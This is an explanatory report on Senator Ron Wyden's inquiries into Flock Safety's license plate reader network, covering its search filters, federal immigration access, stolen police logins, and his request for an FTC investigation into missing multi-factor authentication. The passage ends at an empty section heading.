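# Ron Wyden's scrutiny of Flock Safety and its license plate reader network

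## How Flock's camera network works and why Wyden began to question it

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that sells automated license plate readers (ALPRs), cameras that photograph passing vehicles, turn each plate into text and store it with the time and place. Its main customers are police departments, and most of them let other departments search what their cameras record. In the summer of 2025, Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, began asking the company who was searching those records and why. He first negotiated privacy protections for drivers in his state. He then concluded that the protections did not work, advised communities to remove the cameras, and asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Flock's security.

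British developers built license plate readers in the mid-1970s for terrorism investigations, according to *What We Know*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Seets, 2026). Flock, founded in 2017, made the readers cheap and solar-powered and connected them to one another.

### From photograph to search result

When a car passes a Flock camera, the camera takes roughly six to 12 still images and sends them over the cellular network to Flock's cloud storage, according to a ZDNET article quoted by the blog beSpacific. Flock's software reads the plate with machine learning models trained on the plate designs of all 50 states, while basic character recognition just reports whatever letters and digits it finds, as Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley (2026), explained in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*. Each reading has a confidence score, which estimates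 how likely it is to be correct. The software also uses the images to identify the car's make, model, color and direction of travel, along with details such as damage or bumper stickers.

Next the system compares the plate and its issuing state with hot lists, which police keep of stolen cars and other vehicles they want to find. A match sends an alert to an officer, unless the confidence score is low. The officer should check the plate by eye before stopping anyone. Langley puts the error rate at fewer than nine "human-reported errors" per million alerts, which excludes errors nobody reported. Police audits have produced far worse numbers. One California department found 71% of its alerts wrong, and Los Angeles police stopped 161 vehicles in two months that the system had incorrectly flagged as stolen, according to a letter that Sen. Josh Hawley's office published in *Chairman Hawley Investigates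 AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026).

The Oregon car is on no hot list, so no alert goes out, but its record stays in the database. In 2025 Flock deleted plate records after 30 days by default, though agencies could choose a different retention period. In August 2026 the company cut the default to seven days but let existing customers keep the period they had.

An officer can search for a car during that time by its full or partial plate number, or by features such as its color and make, a roof rack, a broken window or a bumper sticker, as the University of Washington Center for Human Rights reported in *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). Other functions reportedly list the vehicles that visited a chosen place, or those that often appear near one another. In August 2025 Flock announced a tool that takes requests in ordinary language, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial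 Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). Some officers have searched for people rather than cars. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* gives "person on skateboard" as one of at least hundreds of such searches.

Software makes the volume of data usable. In *Statement of Chad A. Marlow*, Marlow (2026) told a Senate subcommittee that Flock collects more than 20 billion scans a month, or about 57 for each person in the country. Marlow works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against Flock, but his point that no human staff could review that many photographs is hard to dispute.

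Officers also don't ordinarily need a warrant to search a plate database. Several trial courts have upheld warrantless searches, and no federal appeals court had decided the question as of July 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025). The service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026) reports that Congress has passed no law specifically on police use of the technology. The remaining limits are state law, where there is any, and the sharing settings of the agency that owns the camera.

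### Who can search whose cameras

By default, only the customer that paid for a camera can search its data. A police department can then share its cameras with particular agencies, all agencies within a set distance, or all agencies in its state. The widest setting is the National Lookup Tool, which lets each enrolled police agency search the camera data of all the others. Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by Langley, presents the tool as a way to trace known cars across the country in trafficking and missing-person cases. It says the tool accepts only complete plate numbers, so officers cannot use it to search nationwide for a car with a particular bumper sticker.

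Most departments change the default. In August 2025 Flock told Wyden's staff that 75% of its law enforcement customers had enrolled in the National Lookup Tool, according to a letter Wyden sent to Langley that October (Wyden, 2025). He offered two likely reasons. First, Flock lets an agency search everyone else's cameras only if it shares its own, so a small-town department that wants to trace a stolen car across a state line must let thousands of people outside the department search its residents' movements. Second, Flock had assured customers that the Department of Homeland Security had no access, which the company later admitted was wrong. The sharing rule gives departments an incentive to enroll whatever they believed about federal access.

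Suppose the Oregon town's police have enrolled and it is the summer of 2025. An officer in another state enters the car's full plate number and, when prompted by Flock's system, a reason for the search. The system returns the times and places at which cameras in the Oregon town and every other enrolled community recorded the car. Nobody in Oregon has to approve the search. It appears afterwards in the Oregon department's audit log, which lists the searching agency, the plate and the stated reason, but not the results. The department decides whether anyone reads the log.

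The same search would have found nothing there if the town had made a different choice. Police in Eugene told Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2025) that they shared data only with other Oregon agencies. Oregon had no statewide rule on the matter until March 31, 2026, when Senate Bill 1516 took effect. Willamette Week (2026) reported that the law requires agencies to delete plate data after 30 days unless an investigation needs it, forbids uses that violate the state's sanctuary law, and makes officers log when and why they search. Flock had already limited searches in some states, but Oregon was not among them. It turned off the National Lookup Tool for California agencies in March 2025, according to a notice to those agencies from Flock Safety (2026). By June, 404 Media found, it had stopped agencies across the country from searching cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia.

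How much such a search can reveal depends on the number of cameras. In October 2025 Wyden called Flock's network of surveillance cameras the largest in the United States, with a reported 5,000 police departments, 1,000 businesses and numerous homeowners' associations as customers across 49 states. The University of Washington researchers put it at more than 80,000 cameras that month. By August 2026 Hawley was citing a company figure of more than 120,000. Counts from outside the company are slightly lower. The Congressional Research Service reported that volunteers had mapped over 137,000 plate readers of all brands by the end of that month, and that more than 80% were Flock's, or about 110,000. Seets, also using crowdsourced maps, put the number at more than 100,000 in November. The company's growth has since fallen short of its expectations, and in December 2026 it announced nearly 400 job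 cuts, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

### The searches that prompted the inquiry

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's network for a woman's car. He entered "had an abortion, search for female" as the reason. He ran the search twice, according to logs obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. The first search went back one week and covered 17,684 cameras. The second went back a month and covered 83,345 cameras on 6,809 networks, some of them in Illinois and Washington, where abortion is legal.

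When 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide* revealed the search later that month, the sheriff said it was run because the woman's family feared for her safety. Flock repeated this account in June, when Langley wrote that deputies were looking for a missing person, that she "was never under criminal investigation," and that reports to the contrary were clickbait.

Records that EFF published in October contradict much of this. The deputies had opened a "death investigation" into what they called a non-viable fetus. The woman's partner, whom prosecutors later charged over an assault on her, had called them about two weeks after the abortion, which makes it hard to believe that anyone feared she was bleeding to death. The lead detective swore in an affidavit that investigators had asked the district attorney's office about charging her and had learned that Texas law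 did not allow it. One document supports the sheriff. The sergeant who ran the searches wrote that he had heard there was a lot of blood at the house and worried that the partner had hurt her. But he wrote this almost a month later, after the story had broken, and the detective who was at the scene mentioned no blood.

Flock was right that nobody charged the woman, but police did investigate her. The sergeant's motive remains unclear. It hardly matters for the network's design, because the system searched cameras in two states that protect abortion even though an officer had typed the word "abortion" into it.

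Immigration enforcement was the other reason Wyden began to question Flock. Also in May, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* drew on search logs from the police department in Danville, Illinois. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, had no contract with Flock, but local officers ran searches on its behalf. The logs showed more than 4,000 searches that police had made at federal agents' request, as a favor to them, or with a possible immigration purpose, with listed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT." In Virginia, reporters later counted about 3,000 immigration-related searches among more than 7 million that outside agencies had made of the state's data in a year, according to the ACLU. One sheriff's office there confirmed that it had searched because federal agents asked.

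Three thousand in 7 million is a tiny share, but the count depends on what officers chose to write down. It would miss an immigration search labeled "investigation." It can also include searches unrelated to immigration, because local police work with Homeland Security agents on trafficking and burglary cases, as Langley pointed out in June. He argued that cooperation with federal agents was "a local decision." That argument works for a department's own cameras, but it is weaker when a department in a state that helps ICE can search cameras in a state whose law forbids such help.

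### What Wyden could and could not demand

Wyden has sat in the Senate since 1996 and has served on its intelligence committee for most of that time. On surveillance, he is best known for asking the director of national intelligence in March 2013 whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no, and Edward Snowden's leaks showed otherwise three months later. The Flock affair involved two subjects Wyden was already working on, as two releases from his office show. In June 2025 he backed a bill to protect reproductive health data, according to *Wyden, Colleagues Reintroduce Bill to Protect Reproductive and Sexual Health Data* (2025). In July he and Steve Daines, a Republican senator from Montana, reintroduced a bill that would require police to get a warrant before using devices that track mobile phones, according to *Wyden, Lieu, Daines, and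 McClintock Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Americans* (2025).

Wyden turned to Flock that summer in response to the press reports. After confirming with Oregon's attorney general and state police that the state had no policy on plate readers, he asked the company for protections it had already given Illinois. *Wyden Announces Agreement by License Plate Surveillance Tech Company* (2025), released by his office on July 25, reports that Flock agreed. His staff kept asking questions after the agreement.

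Flock did not have to answer Wyden. Congressional committees can compel testimony and documents by subpoena, but Republicans controlled the committees of both chambers in 2025, so Wyden, a Democrat, could only request information. He could publish Flock's replies or its failure to reply, and he could urge a regulator to act, but he could not order it to. Flock voluntarily told Wyden much of what he learned about the company, including the 75% figure.

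On August 6, 2025, House Democrats Robert Garcia and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior minority members of the House Oversight Committee and one of its subcommittees, wrote to Langley about the Texas search and the immigration searches. They asked for a list of every National Lookup search that mentioned abortion, ICE or Customs and Border Protection, any contracts with ICE, and how many times Flock had blocked a search because of its stated reason. The letter, released by Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi's office (2025), also relayed a complaint from police in Mount Prospect, Illinois, whose cameras were among those the Texas sergeant had searched. They said they had joined the National Lookup program without knowing that it would let other agencies search their data with no agreement between them. Krishnamoorthi's office called the inquiry a "formal investigation" in *Ranking Members Krishnamoorthi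 and Garcia Demand Accountability from Flock Group Inc* (2025), but the signers had no power to enforce the letter's deadlines.

A committee chairman has more means of investigating a company. Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation of Flock in August 2026 and held a hearing on September 23. Six days before the hearing, Wyden and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, were still requesting information from Langley by letter, as Porter (2026) reported in *Sen. Wyden presses Flock CEO over allegations of surveillance platform abuse*.

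## The Oregon search filters and federal access to local data

In July 2025 Wyden asked Flock to give Oregon the search filters it was already running on data from Illinois, California, Colorado and Washington. The filters block a search when its stated reason contains terms linked to abortion or immigration. Flock agreed by email, a Wyden spokesperson told Lookout Eugene-Springfield, and the filter took effect in Oregon on July 25.

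The filter blocks searches of a protected agency's data based on keywords in the reason an officer enters. Flock Safety later explained to police in California that the system does not query that data if the reason contains a blocked keyword. The filter would have kept the Texas sergeant who typed that a woman "had an abortion" from seeing records from Oregon cameras, but he would still have seen those from states without a filter.

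The agreement covered only searches by police in other states, so Oregon officers' own searches were not filtered. Departments elsewhere could still run searches for what Sen. Ron Wyden's office called "other legitimate law enforcement purposes" on any data Oregon agencies had chosen to share. Oregon police credited data sharing with helping to find a man in Washington state whom they suspected of setting a Springfield fire that killed two people. Springfield's department, which had not yet installed its first camera, asked Flock for its own, stricter filter, which removes the city's cameras from any search with a prohibited reason, even one by a Springfield officer.

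Flock had already used a stronger measure in California. In June 2025, it blocked out-of-state agencies from setting up data sharing with any California agency and, with its customers' consent, revoked the remaining arrangements. Because this limit depends on who is searching, an officer can't get around it by wording a search differently. Flock described the measure as a way to comply with California law. Oregon had no such law in 2025, and Wyden's agreement did not change each department's sharing settings.

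Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, called the agreement "a meaningful step in the right direction." Eyes Off Eugene, a citizens' group that opposes the cameras, called it "ineffective." The group argued that officers need to give only a vague reason, and audits around the country had turned up reasons such as "search." Wyden agreed with the group less than three months later.

### Why Wyden called the filter meaningless

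Wyden's argument in his October 16, 2025 letter to Langley relies largely on what Flock had told his staff. By default, an officer who searched Flock's network typed a reason into a text box that accepted any entry. Flock confirmed that it did not require a case-specific reason or forbid generic ones such as "investigation" or "crime." The filter checked the officer's entry for prohibited terms. "Investigation" is not one of them and would be hard to prohibit, since it describes most of what detectives do. An officer looking for a woman who had crossed into Oregon for an abortion could therefore type "investigation" and get the Oregon records.

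An Oregon department could do little about this. Flock let customers replace the text box with a menu of predefined reasons, but only for their own employees. No customer could control what officers at other agencies entered when they searched its cameras, and the filter examined only that entry.

Flock offered a setting that let agencies require officers to enter a case number for each search. According to Wyden, officers at agencies that turned it on no longer had to give a reason when they searched other agencies' data, so the Oregon filter had no stated reason to check and could not block those searches. Flock removed the setting on August 18, shortly after Wyden's staff asked about it, and told them the next day. The filter and the setting had been running together for 24 days. Wyden did not say how many agencies had used the setting.

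Wyden showed that generic reasons were common by citing a dataset that EFF had obtained through a public records request. It covers 11.4 million nationwide searches over six months. More than 14% of them, about 1.6 million searches or close to 9,000 a day, gave only the word "investigation" as the reason, with no case number. The total number of uninformative reasons must be higher, because this count leaves out other vague entries such as "crime" and "search."

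A keyword filter can't tell a stolen-car case from an immigration case in those 1.6 million searches. Most of the officers who typed "investigation" were probably investigating ordinary crimes and kept the entry short to save time, so the figure isn't a count of abuses. It also doesn't show how many of the searches reached Oregon cameras.

Wyden went beyond the data when he called the known abortion and immigration searches "likely just the tip of the iceberg" and presumed that most officers making such searches would not state the purpose. The second claim doesn't fit well with the Texas and Danville searches, in which officers stated the purpose openly. But many of those officers had no reason to hide it, since nothing happened when they stated it. A filter gives officers a reason to hide the purpose. An officer who gets no Oregon results after typing "immigration" can search again with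 a vaguer word, which also makes the audit log less useful. Nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

The filter has some value. It stops careless searches, and an officer who wants to get around it has to write something evasive in a permanent record. Wyden's wording allows for this more than the press coverage suggested. He wrote that the protection is "meaningless" when officers give generic reasons or none, which leaves open the possibility that it works when officers are honest. A community has the least reason to fear honest officers, but judging by the Danville logs, there appear to have been many of them.

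Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, replied the same day that he was disappointed and rejected the conclusion that abuse was inevitable, according to *Sen. Ron Wyden says he's concerned*, a report by the Oregon public radio station KLCC. He argued that the number of "credibly alleged abuses" across the 6,000 communities using Flock's devices was statistically negligible. He also complained that critics were using the company's openness against it, which is partly fair, since several of the most damaging facts in Wyden's letter came from Flock.

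Later figures give some idea of what "negligible" might mean. *Congress is playing catch-up with Flock cameras* (Jones, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senators Raphael Warnock and Katie Britt counted at least 50 officers who had been charged or accused over unauthorized use of plate readers. At least 30 of the cases involved alleged stalking of current, former or prospective partners. Flock has about 140,000 monthly users, so even if all 50 officers had used its system, that would be about one user in 2,800. But this counts only known cases, and an auditor can learn very little from a search labeled "investigation," so one would expect few known abuses even if abuse were common. Neither Haley nor Wyden could show whether abuse was rare or common.

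### How federal agents reached local cameras

The October letter also dealt with federal access. The most direct route was a pilot earlier in 2025 in which Flock gave several federal agencies access to its search system. In August, the Denver station 9 News revealed that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could search Flock's cameras, including through the National Lookup Tool. In September, in response to Wyden's questions, Flock confirmed to his staff that it had also given access to Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, according to *Wyden Slams Surveillance Tech Company for Ineffective Protections for Oregonians*, published by the senator's office. HSI is the investigative arm of ICE, so a division of the deportation agency had for a time been able to search the network directly. 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy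 All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* led with this finding.

Flock told Wyden that CBP had run about 200 searches during the pilot and HSI about 175, and that the pilot had ended. Wyden gave no figures for the other two agencies and did not break the searches down by purpose.

In several cases, local officers also gave federal agents their Flock logins, and the agents used them to run immigration searches. Wyden later cited one such case, at the police department in Palos Heights, Illinois, in his complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, saying that nobody had detected or blocked the agents. The log records such a search under the local officer's account, so an Oregon department checking who had used its data would see what looked like an ordinary police search.

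An agent's simplest option was to ask a local officer to run the search. The Danville and Virginia counts, each in the thousands, include such searches. The counts are rough and cover different periods, but either is many times larger than the 375 searches that Flock reported for CBP and HSI. Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025) raised reports of immigration searches even in places where local authorities had decided against them. The pilot did the most damage to Flock's credibility, but it was probably a minor source of data for immigration enforcement, and ending it did nothing to stop local officers from running searches for agents.

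The Oregon filter was poorly suited to preventing these forms of federal access. It checked the reason given for a search but not who wanted the results, so a federal agent with a borrowed password could get past it by typing "investigation". The agreement did not cover searches by police in Oregon, including those made on ICE's behalf. Oregon's sanctuary law restricts such help, but the filter did not enforce it.

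### What Flock told its customers

While the pilot was running, Flock told police departments that it had no relationship with the Department of Homeland Security, the parent of both CBP and ICE. It conceded to Wyden's office that "due to internal miscommunication, customers were inaccurately informed." Wyden wrote that Flock had "deceived" them. The two accounts differ over whether anyone at the company knew at the time that the statement was false, and Wyden's letter contains no evidence on that point. An honest mistake is possible at a company where one team runs a trial and another answers customers' questions, though federal immigration access was one of the most sensitive subjects Flock could have got wrong in 2025.

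In August 2026, the California news outlet CalMatters quoted Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy as saying that police departments learned of the pilot only afterwards. Rosenberg was supporting a California bill with a provision written in response to the pilot. By then Flock stated on its website that it had stopped its federal pilots, that sharing with federal agencies was off by default, and that ICE "does not have direct access" to its cameras, systems or data. That wording does not rule out indirect access through a borrowed password or a favor from a local officer.

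Flock has consistently held that decisions about police technology "are best made at the local level," as a spokesperson said when the filter was announced. In February 2026, the company told California agencies that customers own their data, choose whom to share it with, and can withdraw from any sharing arrangement when they like. Customers do control the sharing settings, but a department could not make an informed choice about federal access while Flock was giving it false information, and it could not control the reasons outside officers entered for their searches. Flock's conduct in California also weakens its argument for local control. The company had already made out-of-state sharing impossible for every agency in the state, whatever the agency preferred, when it acknowledged that such sharing had occurred in some communities there and that "clearer guidance and stronger safeguards"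 would have helped.

### Wyden's letters of 2026

On September 17, 2026, Wyden and Adam Schiff wrote to Langley about allegations of unauthorized surveillance, including the tracking of people seeking reproductive health care and immigration-related searches, according to Porter. Wyden had first asked about much the same subjects more than a year earlier. Coffey (2026) reported in *Sen. Schiff questions Flock Safety over ICE access* that ICE's access was the main concern in Schiff's home state, where the law bans local police from sharing plate data with federal agencies but compliance has been inconsistent. Flock is not known to have answered the letter publicly, and six days later Langley declined to testify at Hawley's subcommittee hearing.

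In October Wyden turned to a form of federal access to local data that does not depend on Flock's search page. The High Intensity Drug Trafficking Area (HIDTA) program is part of the White House's Office of National Drug Control Policy. It copies data from local plate readers into federal databases under agreements with cities and towns, according to *Following 404 Media Investigation, Senator Demands Info* (Koebler, 2026). The records come from cameras made by Flock and competitors such as Axon and Motorola.

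Wyden wrote to the office's director, Sara Carter, asking her to release a privacy review of HIDTA's surveillance programs and a separate analysis of plate reader systems. MITRE, a nonprofit contractor, had finished the review in 2024. It examined how well the programs protect privacy, covering both plate readers and the collection of cell phone data. The office had never published the review and had refused to give it to Wyden's staff.

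The copying matters for the Oregon agreement because the filters apply only to searches in Flock's system. Once a federal database holds a copy of a city's records, an agent can search the copy without entering a reason in Flock's system. Federal agents could therefore have the same records even if Flock is right that ICE has no direct access. The MITRE review might settle how many agencies contribute data, which federal officers can search it and for what purposes. Koebler's report does not establish that anyone has used the HIDTA database for immigration or abortion cases.

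### Menus, offense filters and case codes

In December 2025, after Wyden's October letter, Flock began requiring officers to enter an offense type before a search. They choose it from a menu based on the categories that US police use to report crimes. In August 2026 Langley announced offense filtering, which lets a city choose the offenses for which other agencies may search its cameras. He also said every police search would need a case code by the end of 2026. Agencies had been able to impose that requirement on their own officers since July 2025, and Langley called the results promising.

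The menu addresses part of the objection that Eyes Off Eugene made in the first week. An officer can no longer enter only "investigation" as the reason for a search, and auditors can now sort and count log entries by category. Offense filtering is a bigger improvement because it reverses the way the Oregon filter works. The Oregon filter blocks only searches that contain a listed term, so an officer can get past it with a vague reason. Offense filtering allows only searches in the categories a city has picked, which should block vague entries.

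Both still rely on the searching officer to choose the category honestly. The Texas case shows that an officer might need little dishonesty to evade them. To illustrate offense filtering, Langley gave the example of a city that lets a neighbor search its cameras only for stolen vehicles, missing people or violent crime. Flock had described the Texas search as one for a missing person. If the sergeant had picked that category, the city in Langley's example would have allowed the search, and by Flock's own account the entry would have been correct. The old keyword filter would have blocked the search, at least as the sergeant worded it. A city worried about abortion searches would do better to use both the keyword and offense filters.

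Case codes could help more because they refer to a record outside the search form. An auditor who doubts an entry can ask the searching department for the file and see whether the case exists and what it concerns, rather than argue over what "investigation" meant. But Langley did not describe any automatic check that a code belongs to a real case, so an officer could presumably invent one. To find out, an Oregon department would need the cooperation of the searching department, in Texas for example. Langley also did not specify whether officers must still write a reason next to the code. The setting that Flock removed in August 2025 was flawed because it let a case number replace the reason. With the mandatory offense menu, though, every search would now include at least some explanation.

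Agencies may skip the code in emergencies, and Flock will flag each such search for an administrator to review. This review works if the administrator is independent of the person searching. In one case cited by Warnock and Britt, a police chief allegedly searched for the vehicles of a former partner and her daughter about 600 times in 13 months. An administrator who reports to such a chief is in a weak position to object.

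The changes do little about searches that local officers run at the request of federal agents. An officer helping HSI with a trafficking case can enter a real offense and case code, but so can an officer whose case is mainly a way to locate someone for deportation. The owner of the cameras can't tell from the entry which kind of search it was. A department that wants to rule out deportation searches has to stop sharing data with agencies that cooperate with ICE, which also means giving up their help with stolen cars and murders.

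If police needed a warrant, a judge would examine the reason for a search before it ran. Koebler also reported that in early October 2026 a federal judge held that a police search of Flock's network was unconstitutional and that the officer should have obtained a warrant. The judge described the network as "approaching dragnet-type law enforcement practice." Several other trial courts have upheld warrantless searches.

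## The request for an FTC investigation

Federal agents could use a borrowed login in Palos Heights because Flock's system accepted a correct password alone as proof that the user was a police officer. On November 3, 2025, Wyden and Krishnamoorthi asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate that weakness. In a letter to FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, they accused Flock of "negligent cybersecurity practices" that exposed Americans' movements to hackers and foreign spies (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2025).

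### What one password could open

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to the user's phone, so a thief who has only the password can't log in. Flock confirmed to Congress in October 2025 that it offered MFA but let customers decide whether to use it.

As a second proof of identity, Flock accepted codes sent by text message, which a criminal can intercept, for instance by persuading a phone company to move the officer's number to another phone. A criminal can also trick an officer into typing the password and code into a fake login page, then immediately enter both on the real site. A hardware security key prevents this because it responds only to the web address where the user registered it. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency calls phishing-resistant MFA of this kind the "gold standard," and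 federal agencies have to use it. Flock did not "natively support" it, according to the letter. That wording may not rule out its use by departments that sign in to Flock through their own login service.

About three-quarters of Flock's police customers had enrolled in the National Lookup Tool. A criminal with an officer's stolen login from any of them could trace a car through every enrolled community, and the audit logs would attribute the search to that officer's department.

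### The stolen passwords and the Palos Heights searches

Wyden and Krishnamoorthi wrote that the threat was "not theoretical." Their main evidence was stolen passwords for at least 35 Flock customer accounts. Congressional staff found them using a public search tool run by Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity company that tracks infostealers, which are malicious programs that copy passwords from infected computers.

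The 35 accounts may not all belong to police, since Flock's customers include businesses and homeowners' associations. 404 Media's *Flock Logins Exposed In Malware Infections* describes a similar search that found dozens of logins for Flock-related sites, "likely not all" of them connected to law enforcement. The reporters could not tell whether the passwords still worked, though hackers had taken some as recently as October. A working password alone would not have given access to an account with MFA.

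Security researcher Benn Jordan also gave the two lawmakers' offices a screenshot from a Russian-language cybercrime forum on which Flock accounts "appear to be offered for sale." The seller may have had working logins, expired ones or none at all. Neither the screenshot nor the Hudson Rock data shows that a criminal searched Flock's records. Together they make it likely that criminals had obtained some customers' passwords, and MFA is meant to protect accounts when that happens.

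A Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) agent used the password of a detective in Palos Heights, Illinois, in late January 2025 to search Flock's records for a person suspected of an "immigration violation," according to 404 Media's *Feds Used Local Cop's Password to Do Immigration Surveillance With Flock Cameras*. State law forbids using plate readers for immigration enforcement. The news outlet Unraveled first reported the story after obtaining group chats through a records request.

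The detective's role is a little unclear. According to one record, the agent acted without the detective's knowledge, but the detective confirmed that members of his DEA task force commonly used his login. Both could be true if he had shared the password for drug cases and never heard about this search. A memo by the deputy police chief shows that the department turned on MFA only after a 404 Media reporter had identified the password sharing.

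Wyden and Krishnamoorthi argued that MFA would have required the detective to approve each login from a new computer. That would probably have stopped an agent from using the account without his knowledge, but a detective who wanted to help could still have approved the login or read the code out to a colleague. The case is good evidence that Flock failed to notice when other people used an officer's account, but it provides little evidence about hackers.

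### The four precedents

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers, for example through a false promise about security. A practice can be unfair even if the company has said nothing false. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

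Wyden and Krishnamoorthi called Flock's failure to require MFA "likely an unfair business practice." They cited as precedents the cases against Uber, Chegg, Drizly and Blackbaud, in which they said the FTC had "held" such a failure to be unfair. But the FTC's own documents show that all four companies settled, so none of the cases produced a contested ruling on the question. The press release that accompanied the letter, *Wyden, Krishnamoorthi Urge FTC to Investigate Surveillance Tech Company*, more accurately describes settlements in which the FTC "argued" that the companies had broken the law.

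The letter is wrong about Uber. The FTC's *In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc., Complaint* has two counts, and both allege false or misleading statements, one about how closely Uber monitored employees' access to personal data and the other about how well it secured that data. Neither alleges unfairness. The complaint lists missing MFA among several failures that, "taken together," made the security promise false, including storing sensitive data unencrypted and letting engineers share one key with full access. When the FTC finalized the settlement in October 2018, it told public commenters that the order addressed "deceptive statements" (*In the Matter of Uber Technologies, Inc*, 2018).

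In the other three cases, the FTC charged both unfairness and deception. Chegg, an education company, had not required MFA from employees and contractors who used its databases, and a former contractor took the data of about 40 million users. The FTC's *In the Matter of Chegg, Inc., Complaint* also lists weak password protection, unencrypted data and a lack of security training. It calls the failures inadequate security "taken individually or together." This wording gives Wyden and Krishnamoorthi some support because it implies that one failure might be enough.

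Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, lost the data of 2.5 million people after a hacker got into an executive's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The executive had reused a seven-character password and had not turned on MFA. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Drizly, LLC, Complaint*, the company should have required either unique, complex passwords or MFA. The lack of MFA was again one of many security failures the FTC alleged. The FTC approved the final settlement by a vote of 4 to 0.

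Blackbaud is the closest match to Flock. It stores data for charities, schools and healthcare organizations, and in 2020 an attacker reportedly entered its systems with a customer's login and password. The FTC's *In the Matter of Blackbaud, Inc., Complaint* lists eight security failures, including inadequate MFA "for both employees and customers," and charges them as an unfair practice. A separate count alleges that Blackbaud deceived people about its safeguards. The settlement became final in May 2024 (FTC, 2024). Blackbaud's attacker had to exploit further weaknesses to reach other customers' databases, which someone with a Flock login wouldn't have needed to do because Flock built its system so that one department could search the data of thousands of others.

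The FTC has treated missing MFA as part of an unfair practice in three cases. None rested on missing MFA alone, and in all three someone had already stolen personal data.

### How the test applies to Flock

Injury is the hardest condition to meet. The four complaints concern information such as Social Security numbers, bank details and passwords, and the FTC mostly worried about fraud and identity theft. Flock says its plate readers do not collect names or addresses, but anyone who knows a person's plate number can use the records to learn about visits to a clinic, a church or a support group. The harm need not be financial, since the FTC counted stigma, embarrassment and emotional distress as injuries in the Chegg case. The larger difficulty is that the letter identifies no theft of Flock's plate data. The law lets the FTC act when injury is only "likely," but it would then have to rely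 on inferences from stolen passwords and on the Palos Heights searches.

The second condition is much easier to meet. In the earlier cases, the FTC argued that consumers could not have known about the companies' poor security. Even a driver who knows about Flock's security can't avoid the cameras without giving up driving on the roads they cover. Flock might object that its customers are police departments, which could have turned on MFA themselves. The Blackbaud case weakens that objection, because the FTC treated the people in Blackbaud's customers' databases as the injured consumers.

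Flock would also struggle to show that the benefits of letting police log in without MFA outweighed the risk. Flock had already built the feature, so requiring it would mainly have taken up some of officers' time and led to some complaints to the company. In its complaints against Drizly and Blackbaud, the FTC listed MFA among the inexpensive measures that would probably have prevented the breaches or reduced the damage.

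The FTC's case would be weaker on phishing-resistant MFA. The FTC's *In the Matter of Chegg, Inc., Decision and Order* requires such methods, which should not include text messages, for employees, contractors and affiliates. But Chegg only has to offer ordinary users some form of MFA. Flock could argue that police officers are users and that it had offered them MFA all along. However, an officer can search records of millions of other people, which makes the officer more like a Chegg employee with access to the database than a student logging in to a personal account.

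Wyden and Krishnamoorthi also cited a California law that requires operators of plate reader systems to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices." The FTC doesn't enforce California law, so this part of the letter was more useful to officials and litigants in that state. The lawmakers did not accuse Flock of deception, although the FTC had alleged deception in all four precedents. Flock's false assurances to police about Homeland Security's access might have supported such a claim, but they did not concern passwords.

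### Flock's reply and the move to mandatory MFA

Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, replied that the company had turned MFA on by default for new customers in November 2024, and that 97% of its police customers had enabled it and the rest had declined, according to TechCrunch's *Lawmakers say stolen police logins are exposing Flock surveillance cameras to hackers*.

This answer is better than the letter might suggest. If the 35 stolen passwords had been spread evenly among police customers, only about one would have belonged to an agency without MFA. But they may not have been, since a department that skips MFA may also be careless about malware.

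The remaining 3% would be about 150 of the 5,000 police departments that Wyden and Krishnamoorthi cited. A login from any of them that had enrolled in the National Lookup Tool could have given access to data from across the country. The percentage also counts agencies rather than officers, so it doesn't show how many people could log in with only a password. It also doesn't address the complaint about text-message codes, which a fake login page could capture even at an agency that had enabled MFA.

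Langley announced that at the beginning of August 2026, nine months after the letter, Flock made MFA mandatory for anyone logging in. The rule also covers businesses and other private customers, according to Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026). Langley did not mention the letter, so it is unclear how much it influenced the decision. He also announced a program for outside researchers to report security flaws and said that Bishop Fox, a security firm, was reviewing Flock's products. He promised to publish a summary of the firm's findings in September.

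The new rule settles the letter's main complaint, because a stolen password should no longer be enough to search the network, but it may not fully address phishing. Neither announcement names the authentication methods Flock accepts, so they don't show whether officers can now use hardware security keys or whether text-message codes still work.

No public FTC action against Flock had come to light by December 2026.

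## The advice to remove the cameras and what localities did

In a letter dated October 16, 2025, Wyden commended cities that were reconsidering Flock and concluded that local officials could best protect their residents "by removing Flock from their communities." He sent it 18 days before his request to the FTC. A city council can cancel a camera contract without waiting for a federal regulator.

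### From safeguards to removal

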